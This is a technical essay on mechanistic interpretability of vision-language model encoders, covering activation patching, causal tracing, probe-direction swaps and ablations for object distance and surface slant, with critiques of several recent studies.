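Patching copies activations from a position in one image to the same position in another. This makes distance hard to test, because a van looks smaller as it moves away. With a focal length of 250 pixels, a van 2 m high is 50 pixels tall (about three and a half patches) at 10 m and 17 pixels tall (just over one patch) at 30 m. Its base also appears higher in the image at 30 m. If the researcher copies activations from the 30 m image into every position the van covers in the 10 m image, most of the copied tokens will come from patches of road or background.

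In a simulator, the researcher could make the distant van three times as large so that it covers about as many patches as the near one. But its familiar size would then no longer fit its distance, and the encoder would receive conflicting cues. Copying a larger region that contains the van in both images avoids this, but also copies part of the street. For left and right, Salazar and colleagues could mirror the photograph, but no equally simple edit changes only the distance.

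Both images also need the same number of tokens. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-VL, which produces more tokens for larger images. It therefore uses 197 pairs of images on identical canvases of 768×768 pixels, so that the input length and the position of the last prompt token match.

The effect of a patch also depends on which tokens it covers, and not only on how many. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, blurred, darkened or added noise to images until models gave wrong answers, then restored tokens from the clean image. They ranked each token by

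(c − x) · ∇ log p(a)

where c is the token's clean vector, x its degraded vector, and ∇ log p(a) the direction in which a change to x most increases the log-probability of the answer a that the model gave for the clean image. In four models with vision encoders, restoring the top 12 to 23 encoder tokens repaired half as many answers as restoring all of them. In random order, it took four to fifteen times as many.

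This ranking selects tokens by their influence on the answer, regardless of what information they contain. To test whether the van's tokens transmit its distance, a researcher should select them with a mask before seeing any results. The layer at which the patch is applied also matters in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, because with windowed attention, a probe on distant tokens would detect no effect of the patch before block 7.

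### Noise instead of a donor image

A researcher without a matching donor can damage the image and then restore one activation at a time. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used this design, known as causal tracing, on vision encoders. They run the clean image, a corrupted copy, and the corrupted copy with one token restored at one layer. The score is

Γ = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

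For CLIP, s is the similarity between the image and a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". A Γ of 1 means that this single token restores the whole score.

They then asked whether tokens with a high Γ lie on the object that the text describes. Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's Γ and its overlap with the object's box was only 0.062. In six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-2 and SmolVLM, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. S and colleagues conclude that a token can have a strong effect without lying on the relevant object. They plan to compare models from the earliest generation to the newest, but have not yet reported results by generation.

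Their measure of overlap makes the correlation hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the area they cover together. For a patch entirely inside the box, this is the patch's area divided by the box's area, which is small for any large object. They present a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as a mismatch, but a patch completely inside a box about 20 times its size would have about that overlap. Other high-scoring tokens had no overlap, so the conclusion may still be right. Those tokens might hold information about the whole image, or about surroundings that help to identify the object.

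The type of damage also changed the results. The average Γ of the strongest token in LLaVA-1.5 was 0.95 with the kind of noise used to train image generators and 0.64 with blur, while in Qwen-2.5 it was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar dependence in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. When they restored feed-forward outputs in prompts about facts, the peak effect was two to five times as large after adding noise to the subject as after replacing it with another (for example, "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"). They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation and recommend natural replacements instead. In a smaller GPT-2, noise largely removed the usual attention pattern of one component, which then appeared to harm a task it normally helps with.

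Noise also corrupts information about the van's outline, identity and texture as well as its distance, so restoring a token may help recover the output because it carries any of this information. Causal tracing can identify tokens that matter to the output, but linking their effect to distance requires a donor image that differs in distance.

### One block or several

If a researcher overwrites the van's tokens only after block 12, later blocks can revise them. Overwriting them after each of blocks 12 to 16 holds them at the donor's values. This shows how the rest of the network responds to a lasting change, and usually has a larger effect than a single overwrite. It can't show whether the change would persist through those five blocks on its own, because the researcher renews it after each one.

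Measuring the joint effect of several blocks requires patching them together, because adding up their separate effects can overstate it. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) corrupted the image tokens of five models with noise, then restored attention and feed-forward components one at a time or in groups. On average, a group's joint effect was only 0.32 times the sum of its individual effects. When several components supply the same information, the sum counts it more than once. Salazar and colleagues, by contrast, saw no difference between patching single layers and patching windows of neighbouring layers. They replaced the full vectors of whole groups of tokens, and these vectors already contain the contributions of all earlier layers.

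### A later probe or the model's answer

A later probe measures whether a change is still present in the residual stream, but not whether any block has used it. If the distance probes at blocks 12 and 16 have similar weight vectors, persistence can be high even if the blocks in between ignore the change, because it simply stays in the sum. The overlap between the two weight vectors gives the amount to expect from this alone. For a swap along u that changes the component by δ, it is

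δ (w_T · u)

where w_T is the weight vector of the probe at block T. Any difference from this value comes from later blocks that have weakened, strengthened or rewritten the signal.

The model's answer is a stricter test of transfer than the probe's estimate. Suppose the model in the example answers 10 m for the recipient, 25 m for the donor and 13 m after the swap. The transfer to the answer is then 3/15, or 0.2, less than half the transfer to the probe at block 16. Written answers can be too coarse to show small effects, especially if the model tends to give round numbers. Researchers therefore often use logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, which tests counting, compares the logits for the numbers 1 to 9. For answers in metres, one could compare the logits for "10" and "30"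 if the prompt leads the model to write the number immediately.

A null result is also ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda point to language models in which other components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's effect. Salazar and colleagues found that multimodal models can switch to another route through the language model when an intervention blocks the usual one. If projecting out the distance direction leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still use that direction under normal conditions.

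### States that the network never produces

Every patch combines activations that did not occur together. After a whole-state patch, the van's tokens may indicate 30 m while the road around it indicates 10 m. Later blocks might respond to this contradiction instead of the distance. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) argues that replacing all of one image's tokens with another's preserves the scale of the activations, so that changes in the output reflect the image rather than numerical instability. That helps, but activations at a normal scale may still form a combination that no real image would produce.

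A directional swap can create impossible states too, even if the probe is perfect. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of activations that follow a spiral as a quantity t increases:

x(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

A linear probe can read t exactly from the first number. The activations are (0, 1, 0) at t = 0 and (π, −1, 0) at t = π. Replacing the first activation's component along the probe direction with the second's gives (π, 1, 0), which does not occur for any value of t. The probe's output changes fully from 0 to π, but a later block that reads the second number receives the same value as before. Dan's intervention on object depth was less exposed to this problem because it moved the activations in the direction they vary with depth, rather than along a probe's weights.

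Several controls show how much of an effect is due to distance. For whole-state patches, the most useful is a donor with a different street but the same distance as the recipient. In the table above, such a donor shifts the prediction by 3 m, so only about 11 m of the 14 m shift from the 30 m donor can be attributed to distance. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* includes the opposite control, an unrelated donor that matches the usual one in topic and count. If the count causes the effect, the unrelated donor should produce it too.

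A same-distance donor is of little use for a directional swap, because its component along u is already close to the recipient's. Here the researcher can move the activations by the same amount along a random direction v:

x′ = r + (d · u − r · u)v

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a change of the same length can be ordinary along u and extreme along v, or the reverse. The direction of a probe for an unrelated property, such as brightness, is a useful second comparison.

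A reverse patch swaps which image activations are copied from and which they are copied into. Suppose a later block signals "near" only if the van's size and its position on the road both indicate a short distance. Copying only the size information from a near van into the image of a far one changes nothing, because the position still indicates a long distance. A researcher who ran only this patch would wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter. The reverse patch, which copies the size information from the far van into the near image, removes the "near" signal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first kind of patch as a test of whether activations are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and the second as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it.

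However, some reverse patches just repeat the original experiment. Bhutani and colleagues point out that inserting the degraded image tokens into the clean run creates the same state as inserting the clean text tokens into the degraded run. Likewise, copying the van's tokens from donor to recipient is the same as copying all the other tokens from recipient to donor, so agreement between the two results adds no evidence.

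Bhutani and colleagues also check that a null result is not caused by a programming error. They confirm that the replacement code runs, that setting the activations to zero changes at least one answer, and that restoring all clean activations at the earliest point reproduces the clean answer.

### When distance has more than one direction

A directional swap assumes that distance lies along one line in activation space. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that it does not in MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm. In MolmoBot, a vision-language model receives the camera images and the instruction, and a second network generates movements. The researchers moved objects around in simulated houses and probed the vision-language model's last token at layer 21 of 36, counting from 0. The measurement therefore comes from the language model, not the vision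 encoder.

They fitted one probe to distances below 15 cm between the gripper and the object, where the arm has to grasp precisely, and another to distances from 15 to 70 cm. They then removed the far probe's direction and fitted a new far probe, repeating this up to 32 times. The R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while the R² for near distances was still 0.71. Removing the near directions instead reduced the R² mainly for near distances.

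The researchers also fitted two probes to all the distances. For one, they set every distance below 15 cm to 15 cm, and for the other, they set every distance above 15 cm to 15 cm. The cosine between the probes' weight vectors was 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. When the researchers created artificial activations with distance along a single direction, the cosine was 0.95, so the method does not itself produce perpendicular probes. But the 0.04 is weaker evidence than the removal test, because even two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the houses, had a cosine of only about 0.23. Two other robot models showed a similar pattern on recordings of real robots.

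A simplified example shows what a swap would miss. Suppose two perpendicular activations represent the distance D in centimetres. The coarse one is the larger of D and 15, and the fine one is the smaller of D and 15. A probe can recover D over the full range by adding them and subtracting 15. The recipient's object is 5 cm away and the donor's is 12 cm away.

| State | Coarse activation | Fine activation | Probe's prediction (cm) |
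|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Donor | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Recipient after the swap | 18.5 | 8.5 | 12 |

The probe's prediction matches the donor's exactly, but the fine activation has moved only halfway, and the coarse one has moved when it should have stayed the same. No real distance produces this pair of values. A block that uses the fine activation to guide the grasp would receive 8.5 cm, and the weak effect could make it look as if the model hardly used distance. A swap along the coarse direction alone would change nothing.

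The remedy is to swap all the relevant directions together. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span them, the intervention becomes

x′ = r − UUᵀr + UUᵀd

If U contains both directions, the recipient gets the donor's values of 15 and 12. Each added direction also makes the swap more likely to copy something other than distance, so the random control should use as many directions as U.

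The MolmoBot study changed activations to influence the wrist and the gripper but didn't do the same for distance, so it doesn't show that the robot's movements depend on the two distance codes. It also doesn't show that vision encoders separate near from far in the same way. But Zhou and colleagues' results for distance in DINOv2 and Joseph and colleagues' results for motion in V-JEPA 2 suggest that encoders may well use more than one direction. Sanghavi acknowledges that removing a single direction may underestimate the depth signal, and the same caution applies to the persistence of a single-direction swap.

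## Why changes made in early blocks fade and later ones last

No published study appears to have copied the representation of an object's distance from the camera from one image to another at each block of a multimodal model's encoder, then followed it through the merger into the language model. Two experiments come close. One copies whole tokens inside the encoders of three multimodal models, but the distance it tests is between two points on a chart. Sanghavi's experiment swaps distance from the camera along a probe direction, but in the image classifier ViT-B/16. Their results for early blocks look contradictory. Tokens copied at the very start of an encoder completely determine the model's answer, whereas a distance component swapped after the classifier's first block has almost disappeared two blocks later.

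### Whole tokens copied early change the answer

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, drew 768 scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number coordinates. One of their five tasks is to find the distance between two of the shapes. This distance is measurable on the picture, so a model doesn't have to infer it from cues the way it must for the distance to a van.

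The researchers tested LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. They overwrote the recipient plot's tokens with the donor's at one encoder layer at a time, at every position where either plot has a shape. The patch succeeded if the model then gave the donor's answer. At layer 0, it succeeded for every pair in all three models and all five tasks. They note that before the first attention block, this patch replaces one picture with the other, because the two pictures are otherwise identical.

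Deeper in the encoder, copying only the tokens on the shapes had less and less effect compared with copying the whole layer, while the effect of copying the remaining tokens held steady or grew. Copying the whole layer always worked better than copying either group alone, so Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the relevant information spreads over more tokens with depth. S and colleagues saw no comparable pattern in CLIP, where the link between a token's effect and its overlap with the object was weak at every layer and strengthened slightly towards the end. However, their measure of overlap penalises large objects, as the previous section explained.

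In LLaMA-3.2, part of the decline may occur because some encoder features bypass the patch. The language model receives features from six encoder layers, including the 4th, 8th and 16th, so a patch after the 20th layer leaves the recipient's features from those earlier layers unchanged. Similarly, *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) points out that in Qwen3-VL, patching the image tokens at the entrance to the language model does not stop DeepStack from adding unpatched encoder features in the next layers.

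A change made in the early layers can last all the way to the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-block ViT-B/32 image classifier to count black shapes. When they copied a second shape's tokens into a picture with one shape, the answer changed from 1 to 2, but only if they copied them in the early layers.

### A distance component swapped early does not

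Sanghavi's directional swap copies only one dimension out of 768. A probe at each later block then measures how far the predicted distance has moved towards the donor's. The table numbers the blocks from 1 and gives the average effect over the 20 pairs of photographs as a share of the effect at the patched block.

| Swap after | 1 block later | 2 blocks later | 4 blocks later | After the 12th block |
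|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st block | 12.1% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 5th block | 53.5% | 32.3% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| 8th block | 76.4% | 39.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 11th block | 48.3% | – | – | 48.3% |

Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each block. On this reading, later blocks do this from the full representation and overwrite some of the swapped signal. The directions in early blocks would then be fragile statistical correlations, while those in the middle blocks would be stable geometric features.

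The clear contrast in how long changes last is between the first block and the rest. Sanghavi also concludes that the eighth block has the longest reach, but this is based on comparing effects at the twelfth block, where 18% of the eighth block's effect remains after four blocks and 0.6% of the first block's remains after eleven. Over four blocks, a swap after the fifth block keeps 16.6% of its effect and one after the eighth keeps 18.1%, which is hardly a difference for averages over 20 pairs with no reported spread. Persistence also doesn't keep rising with depth, since a swap after the eleventh block loses more of its effect over the next block than a swap after the eighth does.

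This contrast is compatible with the experiments on whole tokens. Just after the embedding, a token still contains all the pixels of its patch, so later blocks can compute the donor's answer from them. A swapped component contains only the early probe's estimate of distance, and everything later blocks would use to compute distance still belongs to the recipient. The swapped estimate therefore fades, but early information in general need not.

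### A signal can seem to fade when nothing overwrites it

Sanghavi expects a signal to persist at close to 100% if the residual stream carries it passively. This holds only if the probes at both blocks read the same direction, but each block has its own probe, and the two directions may differ.

Let u_L be the direction of the probe at the patched block L, scaled to length 1, and w_T the weight vector of the probe at a later block T. The swap adds δu_L to a token. If no later block cancels this change or reacts to it, the token at block T differs by exactly the same δu_L. The later probe's prediction then moves by δ(w_T · u_L), while the prediction at block L moved by δ‖w_L‖. The ratio is

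persistence = (w_T · u_L) / ‖w_L‖ = (‖w_T‖ / ‖w_L‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two probe directions. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) at the first block and (0.6, 0.8) at the second, both of length 1. A swap that adds 10 to the first activation moves the first probe's prediction by 10 and the second's by 6. The whole change is still there, but it registers at 60%.

Fading in Sanghavi's table can therefore mean that later blocks overwrote the signal or that the probe direction rotated. If the weight vectors were equally long and rotation were the only cause, the one-block figures for swaps after the first, fifth and eighth blocks would correspond to angles of 83°, 58° and 40°. The published results don't rule this out. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so the 1.6% and 0.6% that remain of the first block's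 swap are no more than one would expect from unrelated directions.

The lengths of the weight vectors also matter. If activations double in size between two blocks, the later block's probe needs weights only half as large to predict the same distances. That probe would then measure a perfectly carried swap at half the value that the angle alone implies, or 30% in the example.

Weak early probes can lower the figures further, depending on how Sanghavi normalised them. The paper describes the effect as a shift towards the donor's depth, which could mean either persistence or normalised transfer, as defined in the previous section. A weak probe's predictions stay close to the average distance. Suppose its predictions for two photographs differ by only 0.5 m on average, while those of a good probe at a later block differ by 2 m. A swap that shifts the later prediction by the same 0.5 m has a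 persistence of 100% but a transfer of only 25%.

A probe direction can even rotate when the distance signal stays where it is, because a probe also uses its weights to cancel noise. Suppose activation a equals the distance plus some noise, and activation b equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts b from a, so its weights are (1, −1). A swap from 5 m to 15 m along this direction raises a by 5 and lowers b by 5. If a later block adds large, unrelated features to b, the probe there can no longer use b to cancel noise and relies almost entirely on a. Its prediction therefore shifts by only about 5 m, or 50% of the intended change, even though no block has changed the distance signal in a.

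Rotation doesn't rule out Sanghavi's idea that the network recomputes depth. A later block may write a better estimate of distance along a new direction without changing the old one, and the later probe's direction would then shift towards the new one. In the example with (0.6, 0.8), the second activation could be such an addition. The decay in the table isn't enough to show that the network recomputes a quantity or that it erases the earlier version.

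There is better evidence of recomputation for counting. In Huang and Chang's classifier, an extra vector called the CLS token collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that vector at the end. By the middle layers, a linear probe on the CLS token gives the count with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing the whole CLS vector there with one from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. The replacement changed the answer only in the final layers. The network evidently bases its answer on what later blocks add to the CLS token from the patches, rather than on the count already readable there. This test measures the network's own answer, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of probe direction.

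### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The easiest check uses only the saved probe weights. A researcher computes w_T · u_L for each pair of blocks and compares the shift it predicts with the measured one. If the overlap alone predicts the measured 76% between the eighth and ninth blocks, there is no sign that the ninth block overwrote anything. If it predicts 95%, the ninth block removed about a fifth of the effect.

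A fuller measurement records the complete change in the token and not only the probe's prediction. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the shift in the later prediction divides exactly into two parts:

shift at T = δ (w_T · u_L) + Σ w_T · Δ_b

Here Δ_b is the change in what block b adds to the token, and the sum covers all blocks after L up to T. The first part is the swap carried forward, as measured by the later probe. The second part is how the later blocks respond to the swap. The table uses invented numbers for a swap that moved the prediction by 10 m at the patched block.

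| What happened | Carried swap (m) | Reaction of later blocks (m) | Measured shift (m) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction rotated | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| Later blocks cancelled the change | 10 | −6 | 4 | 40% |
| Some of each | 7 | −3 | 4 | 40% |

The measured persistence is the same in every row, so only the two middle columns distinguish the explanations. Splitting the sum by block, or by attention and feed-forward network, can also identify the component that does the cancelling.

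It would also help to know how much of the loss occurs before any later block has acted. A researcher can measure this by fitting two probes at the same block on separate halves of the images, swapping along the direction of one and reading the result with the other. Any loss must then come from uncertainty in the directions. If the two weight vectors were equally long and had a cosine of 0.5, the second probe would register only 50% of a swap along the first. This is a concern for Sanghavi's directions because they were fitted on 675 photographs, and patches from the same photograph have much in common.

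Finally, the patching experiment needs a comparison with other directions. Sanghavi used random directions as a control for the ablation but reports no such control for the patching. If a change of equal size along a brightness direction lasted just as long, the persistence after the eighth block would mostly reflect a general property of the residual stream rather than anything specific to distance.

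### What the ablation result can show

Sanghavi's second intervention removes the probe's direction from the activations and applies the same probe again. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres.

| Output of | Before removal | Probe direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.127 | 2.850 | 1.228 |
| 5th block | 0.875 | 2.291 | 0.874 |
| 6th block | 0.878 | 1.305 | 0.892 |
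| 8th block | 0.875 | 1.601 | 0.874 |
| 12th block | 0.992 | 2.331 | 0.992 |

Removing the probe direction raised the error by 49 to 165% across all blocks. Without that direction, the probe predicts only its constant b, as the previous section showed, so the error of any useful probe will rise. The increase therefore doesn't establish Sanghavi's conclusion that depth is concentrated in a single direction.

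The size of the rise is misleading too. After the sixth block, the probe's constant alone gives an error of 1.305 m, so the best possible constant does at least as well. Even if an intervention destroyed all information about distance, a refitted probe could still predict that best constant. The error could then rise by at most 49% after the fifth block, from 0.875 to 1.305 m, and by at most 16% at the embedding. Sanghavi reports rises of 162% and 153%. The excess comes from constants that are poor guesses on their own, because each was set to work with the rest of its probe's prediction.

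Sanghavi argues that a gradual version of the experiment answers the charge of circularity. When the ablation removes only a share α of the component, the error grows smoothly with α, and a probe that had memorised an arbitrary direction should degrade erratically instead. The formula for the prediction contradicts this:

ŷ = (1 − α)(w · x) + b

The predictions move linearly towards b for any weight vector w, even one fitted to noise, so the average error must change continuously.

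In the control, removing a random direction also changes the error more at some layers than the paper's summary reports. The summary puts the change at less than 1%, which is true at the fifth, eighth and twelfth blocks, but the change is 1.6% at the sixth and about 9% at the embedding, with a spread of 0.16 m over ten random directions. The embedding probe may have large weights that nearly cancel, so that even a small disturbance causes a large error. That would fit with an unstable direction, although the paper does not report the size of the weights.

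Sanghavi concedes in the limitations that the ablation shows only that the direction matters to the probe, not that the classifier uses it, but still recommends compressing everything perpendicular to the depth direction. This advice conflicts with the paper's interpretation of the patching results. If later blocks can recompute depth from the other 767 dimensions, those dimensions contain information about depth, and compressing them could destroy it.

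A better ablation would fit a new probe after the removal and would also remove a different direction, the vector c of covariances between each activation and the distance. Removing the component along c leaves every activation uncorrelated with distance in the training images, so no linear probe fitted to those images can predict distance better than a constant. Removing the weight vector w doesn't guarantee this, because another activation may contain a noisier copy of the same quantity. Sanghavi mentions LEACE, a method for linear erasure, as a more thorough alternative but did not apply it.

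Erasing distance in this way would directly test whether later blocks re-derive it. A researcher would erase it after the fifth block, let the remaining blocks run, and fit a new probe after the eighth. If the new probe recovered distance more accurately than position in the picture alone allows, later blocks must have computed it from information that no linear probe could use after the fifth. If it did not, the later estimate probably depended on the earlier one.

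### Why early directions are unstable

The first cause of instability is that tokens in early blocks have exchanged little information. They contain mostly simple features, so a distance probe has to rely on local properties that correlate with distance. Later blocks may well change these properties as they build more complex features.

*Loop to Look Better* (2026) provides some related evidence from six encoders of multimodal models, including those of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. It compared the activations of different blocks using a similarity measure called CKA, and found that the blocks in each encoder fell into a few groups with similar activations. Running several neighbouring blocks repeatedly gave steadier gains when the blocks lay within one of the middle or late groups than when they came very early or crossed a boundary between groups. This suggests that neighbouring blocks in the middle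 and late encoder work on more compatible representations, but it doesn't show that distance keeps the same direction there. CKA ignores rotations of the whole activation space, so two blocks can be almost identical by this measure while their probe directions differ completely.

Position causes a different problem because, as an earlier section explained, a probe can learn a typical distance for each place in the picture even from a network with random weights. ViT-B/16 adds the same position vector to a given patch in every image, so this vector cancels out when a swap exchanges components between the same position in two images. At the embedding, the swap therefore transfers only the difference in the patches' own pixels. If the probe has learned that dark patches tend to be farther away, the swap makes the patch slightly darker or lighter. After the first block, the tokens contain slightly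 more than that, but probably not much. Later blocks that estimate distance from the layout of the room are unlikely to pass such a signal on.

In Qwen2.5-VL, tokens also receive position information that patching the residual stream does not change, because each block rotates its queries and keys according to row and column. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) altered these rotations while keeping the image content fixed. Its results suggest that the rotations in the full-attention blocks shape the left or right direction that image tokens carry, though the paper has not tested the whole chain from the rotations to the model's answer. This implies that later blocks could rebuild any part of a distance estimate that depends on position, regardless of what a researcher swapped in earlier blocks.

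Weak probes also add noise. When a probe explains little of the variation in distance, its weights depend more on accidents of the training images, and a different set of photographs would give a different direction. Part of the swap after the first block then lies along directions unrelated to distance in new images, and there is no reason to expect that part to affect a later probe's output.

An experiment on surface slant could separate the effect of weak probes from the other causes. In the dotted images of Zhang and colleagues, probes can recover optical slant almost perfectly at every block of the encoder. If a swap of optical slant after the first block still faded quickly, weak probes could not be the reason. The experiment would need only the existing images and probes and the public weights of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

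### What would count as consolidation

Probe scores for distance level off in the middle of an encoder, and swaps made there last longer than earlier ones. Calling distance "consolidated" should require more than level probe scores. Distance is consolidated at a block if all of the following hold.

1. A linear probe reads it on new scenes, better than position and simple measurements of the picture allow.
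2. Probes fitted to different images at that block have nearly the same direction.
3. A swap along this direction is still present at the encoder's exit. The researcher measures it along the original direction as well as with the later probe, and it exceeds the effect of equal changes along unrelated directions.
4. The swap changes what later stages compute, so that the model's answer or another output moves towards the donor's distance.

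Before seeing the results, a researcher should choose what share of the swap must survive for the change to count as lasting. Half would be a modest requirement. Changes that start at different blocks should also be compared over the same number of subsequent blocks, because a change made after the first block passes through many more blocks before the output than a later one does.

Huang and Chang's results show why the fourth condition is necessary. In the last layers of their classifier, a probe can read the total count from the tokens on the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing these tokens has no effect on the answer, so the network no longer uses the count stored there.

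The reverse is true in their middle layers. The researchers used two pictures, one with two shapes and one with only one of those shapes, and copied the shared shape's token from the first into the second. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the number of visible shapes stayed the same and probes could read the count from such tokens only poorly. With more shapes, copying a token moved the answer in the right direction but often not far enough. For example, copying one token from a picture of four shapes into a picture of one raised the answer to 2 at best. A quantity can thus influence the output before it is consolidated, in a form that a linear probe largely misses.

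Sanghavi's fifth to eighth blocks come close to meeting the first condition, since the trained network clearly outperforms one with random weights, but the paper doesn't compare the probes with measurements from the picture. It is unknown whether the directions are stable. A shift in later probes meets only part of the third condition, because the experiment didn't measure the classifier's output. In multimodal models, the exit in the third condition can also be in more than one place. In LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen3-VL, the language model takes some features from earlier blocks, and those features will lack a distance signal that consolidates late in the encoder.

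## What happens at the merger, the projector and multi-depth connections

A quantity that is decodable inside the encoder can help the language model only if the step between the two preserves it. All models change the width of the vectors at this step. Some also pool neighbouring tokens, and some take features from several encoder blocks rather than one.

### What each operation does to a distance

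The merger in Qwen2.5-VL joins the vectors of four neighbouring tokens end to end and passes them to a two-layer network. If two of the tokens lie on the edge of a van 10 m away and the other two lie on a wall 30 m away, the network receives both distances, whereas an average of the four would indicate 20 m, where there is nothing. The network still has to fit the van and the wall into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Each merged token covers 28×28 pixels, and the 2 m van from the patching example is only 17 pixels tall at 30 m, so at that distance it always shares its tokens with the background.

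A linear map from 1,280 numbers to 2,048 can preserve every direction, so a change of width doesn't necessarily lose information. A map from 5,120 to 2,048 discards at least 3,072 directions. Distance may take up only a few directions, so the smaller output could still hold it, but whether the map preserves it depends on what the network learned in training.

Injecting features from another encoder block means adding a vector m to the token h inside the language model. A layer that reads distance along a direction w then receives

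w · (h + m) = w · h + w · m

If h alone indicates 18 m and the true distance is 20 m, an injected component that adds 2 m corrects the estimate. h and the injected component can also encode distance along different directions, and later layers can then rely on either.

### Slant before and after Qwen2.5-VL's merger

Zhang and colleagues found that slant scores recover somewhat at the merger after their decline in the last encoder blocks.

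| Position | Physical slant (R²) | Field of view (R²) | Optical slant (R²) | Sign (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best block | 0.879 | 0.920 | 0.992–0.998 | 0.995 |
| Block 31 (last) | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.992–0.998 | 0.96 |
| Merger output | 0.828 | 0.884 | 0.988 | 0.96 |

They suggest that joining 2×2 tokens reintroduces local structure that the late blocks had redistributed. Joining alone can't do this in their set-up, because they average all tokens before fitting the probe. If the merger were linear, the average of its 64 outputs would depend only on four averages of the encoder's tokens, one for each corner of the 2×2 groups. In a random dot pattern, those four averages are nearly the same, so any local structure in the averaged output must come from the merger's nonlinear step, which can respond to particular combinations of neighbours before the averaging. But a nonlinear network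 that processed each token separately could also help, for example by responding to large dots only near the fold.

A simpler explanation is that the probe has 2,048 inputs after the merger and 1,280 before it, with the same ridge penalty of 1. Whether extra inputs help depends on the number of training images, which the paper gives as 400 in one place and 2,000 in another. For regression without a penalty on n images and p independent random inputs, the noise in the fitted weights adds this multiple of the noise variance to the test error:

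p / (n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and n / (p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1

| Training images | 1,280 inputs | 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 43 |

The wider probe would be less noisy with 400 images, but with 2,000 it has just enough weights to fit every training image exactly, which is the worst case. Real activations are correlated and the penalty dampens the effect, so the table shows only its direction. The final test on the merger's output, which gives the same R² of 0.828, is described as using 2,000 training images. If it did use 2,000, the probe's width is a poor explanation for the recovery.

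The size of the activations is a better candidate explanation, because a fixed penalty reduces overfitting more if the merger's outputs are smaller than those of block 31. The sign accuracy fits this kind of explanation. Most of the variation in signed physical slant comes from the sign, as an earlier section showed, yet the sign is no easier to classify after the merger than before it. The higher R² therefore need not mean that the merger made the geometry clearer. To test this, a researcher could choose the penalty separately at each position and compare the trained merger with a randomly initialised one of the same shape.

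### How much geometry arrives

The recovery matters less than the level of the scores. Optical slant, field of view and sign together determine physical slant, and probes can read all three from the tokens that enter the language model. An R² of 0.988 for optical slant corresponds to a typical error of 1.2°. For the correction FOV/4, an R² of 0.884 corresponds to 1.5°. If these errors are independent, a network that first determined the sign and then added or subtracted the correction would estimate the steepness of the surface to within about

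√(1.2² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.9°

and would have the right sign in 96% of the pictures. The linear probe's typical error for signed physical slant is about 18°. A weighted sum can't multiply steepness by sign, so it would miss much of this information even if both inputs were perfect. The estimate may be optimistic for slants that were not in the training pictures.

Zhang and colleagues report an R² for physical slant of 0.890 after the projector in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.893 in PaliGemma, whose projectors both treat each token separately. These scores are 98% and 96% of the best scores inside the two encoders, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5-VL. All three models' R² values are below the 0.926 that the sign of the slant alone would achieve, so they are weaker evidence of graded slant than the separate scores for Qwen2.5-VL.

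### Objects at increasing distance

Theodoridis and colleagues traced simpler concepts through the encoder, projector and language model of six small models. They used the driving simulator CARLA to make sets of pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road or which way a bicycle is heading. They placed the object 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 m away (starting at 10 m for the pedestrian at the roadside) and trained separate probes for each distance. They did not train any probe to predict distance, so the results show only how well probes could detect each concept as the distance increased.

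For each class and distance, they used 400 pictures for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, mostly from different simulated towns. They rescaled each activation to a standard spread and reported accuracy above chance:

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing. With two classes, 90% correct becomes 80%. In the encoder they tested an average over the whole picture and, for spatial concepts, a pair of averages over its left and right regions. In the language model they added the last token of the prompt.

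| Concept | Encoder, whole-picture average | Encoder, left and right averages | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | Near perfect at 5–20 m, lower at 30–50 m | – | Improves at longer distances |
| Truck's active blinker | Near zero | 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL at 5 m | Rises from about 10% to 90% in the middle layers at short distances |
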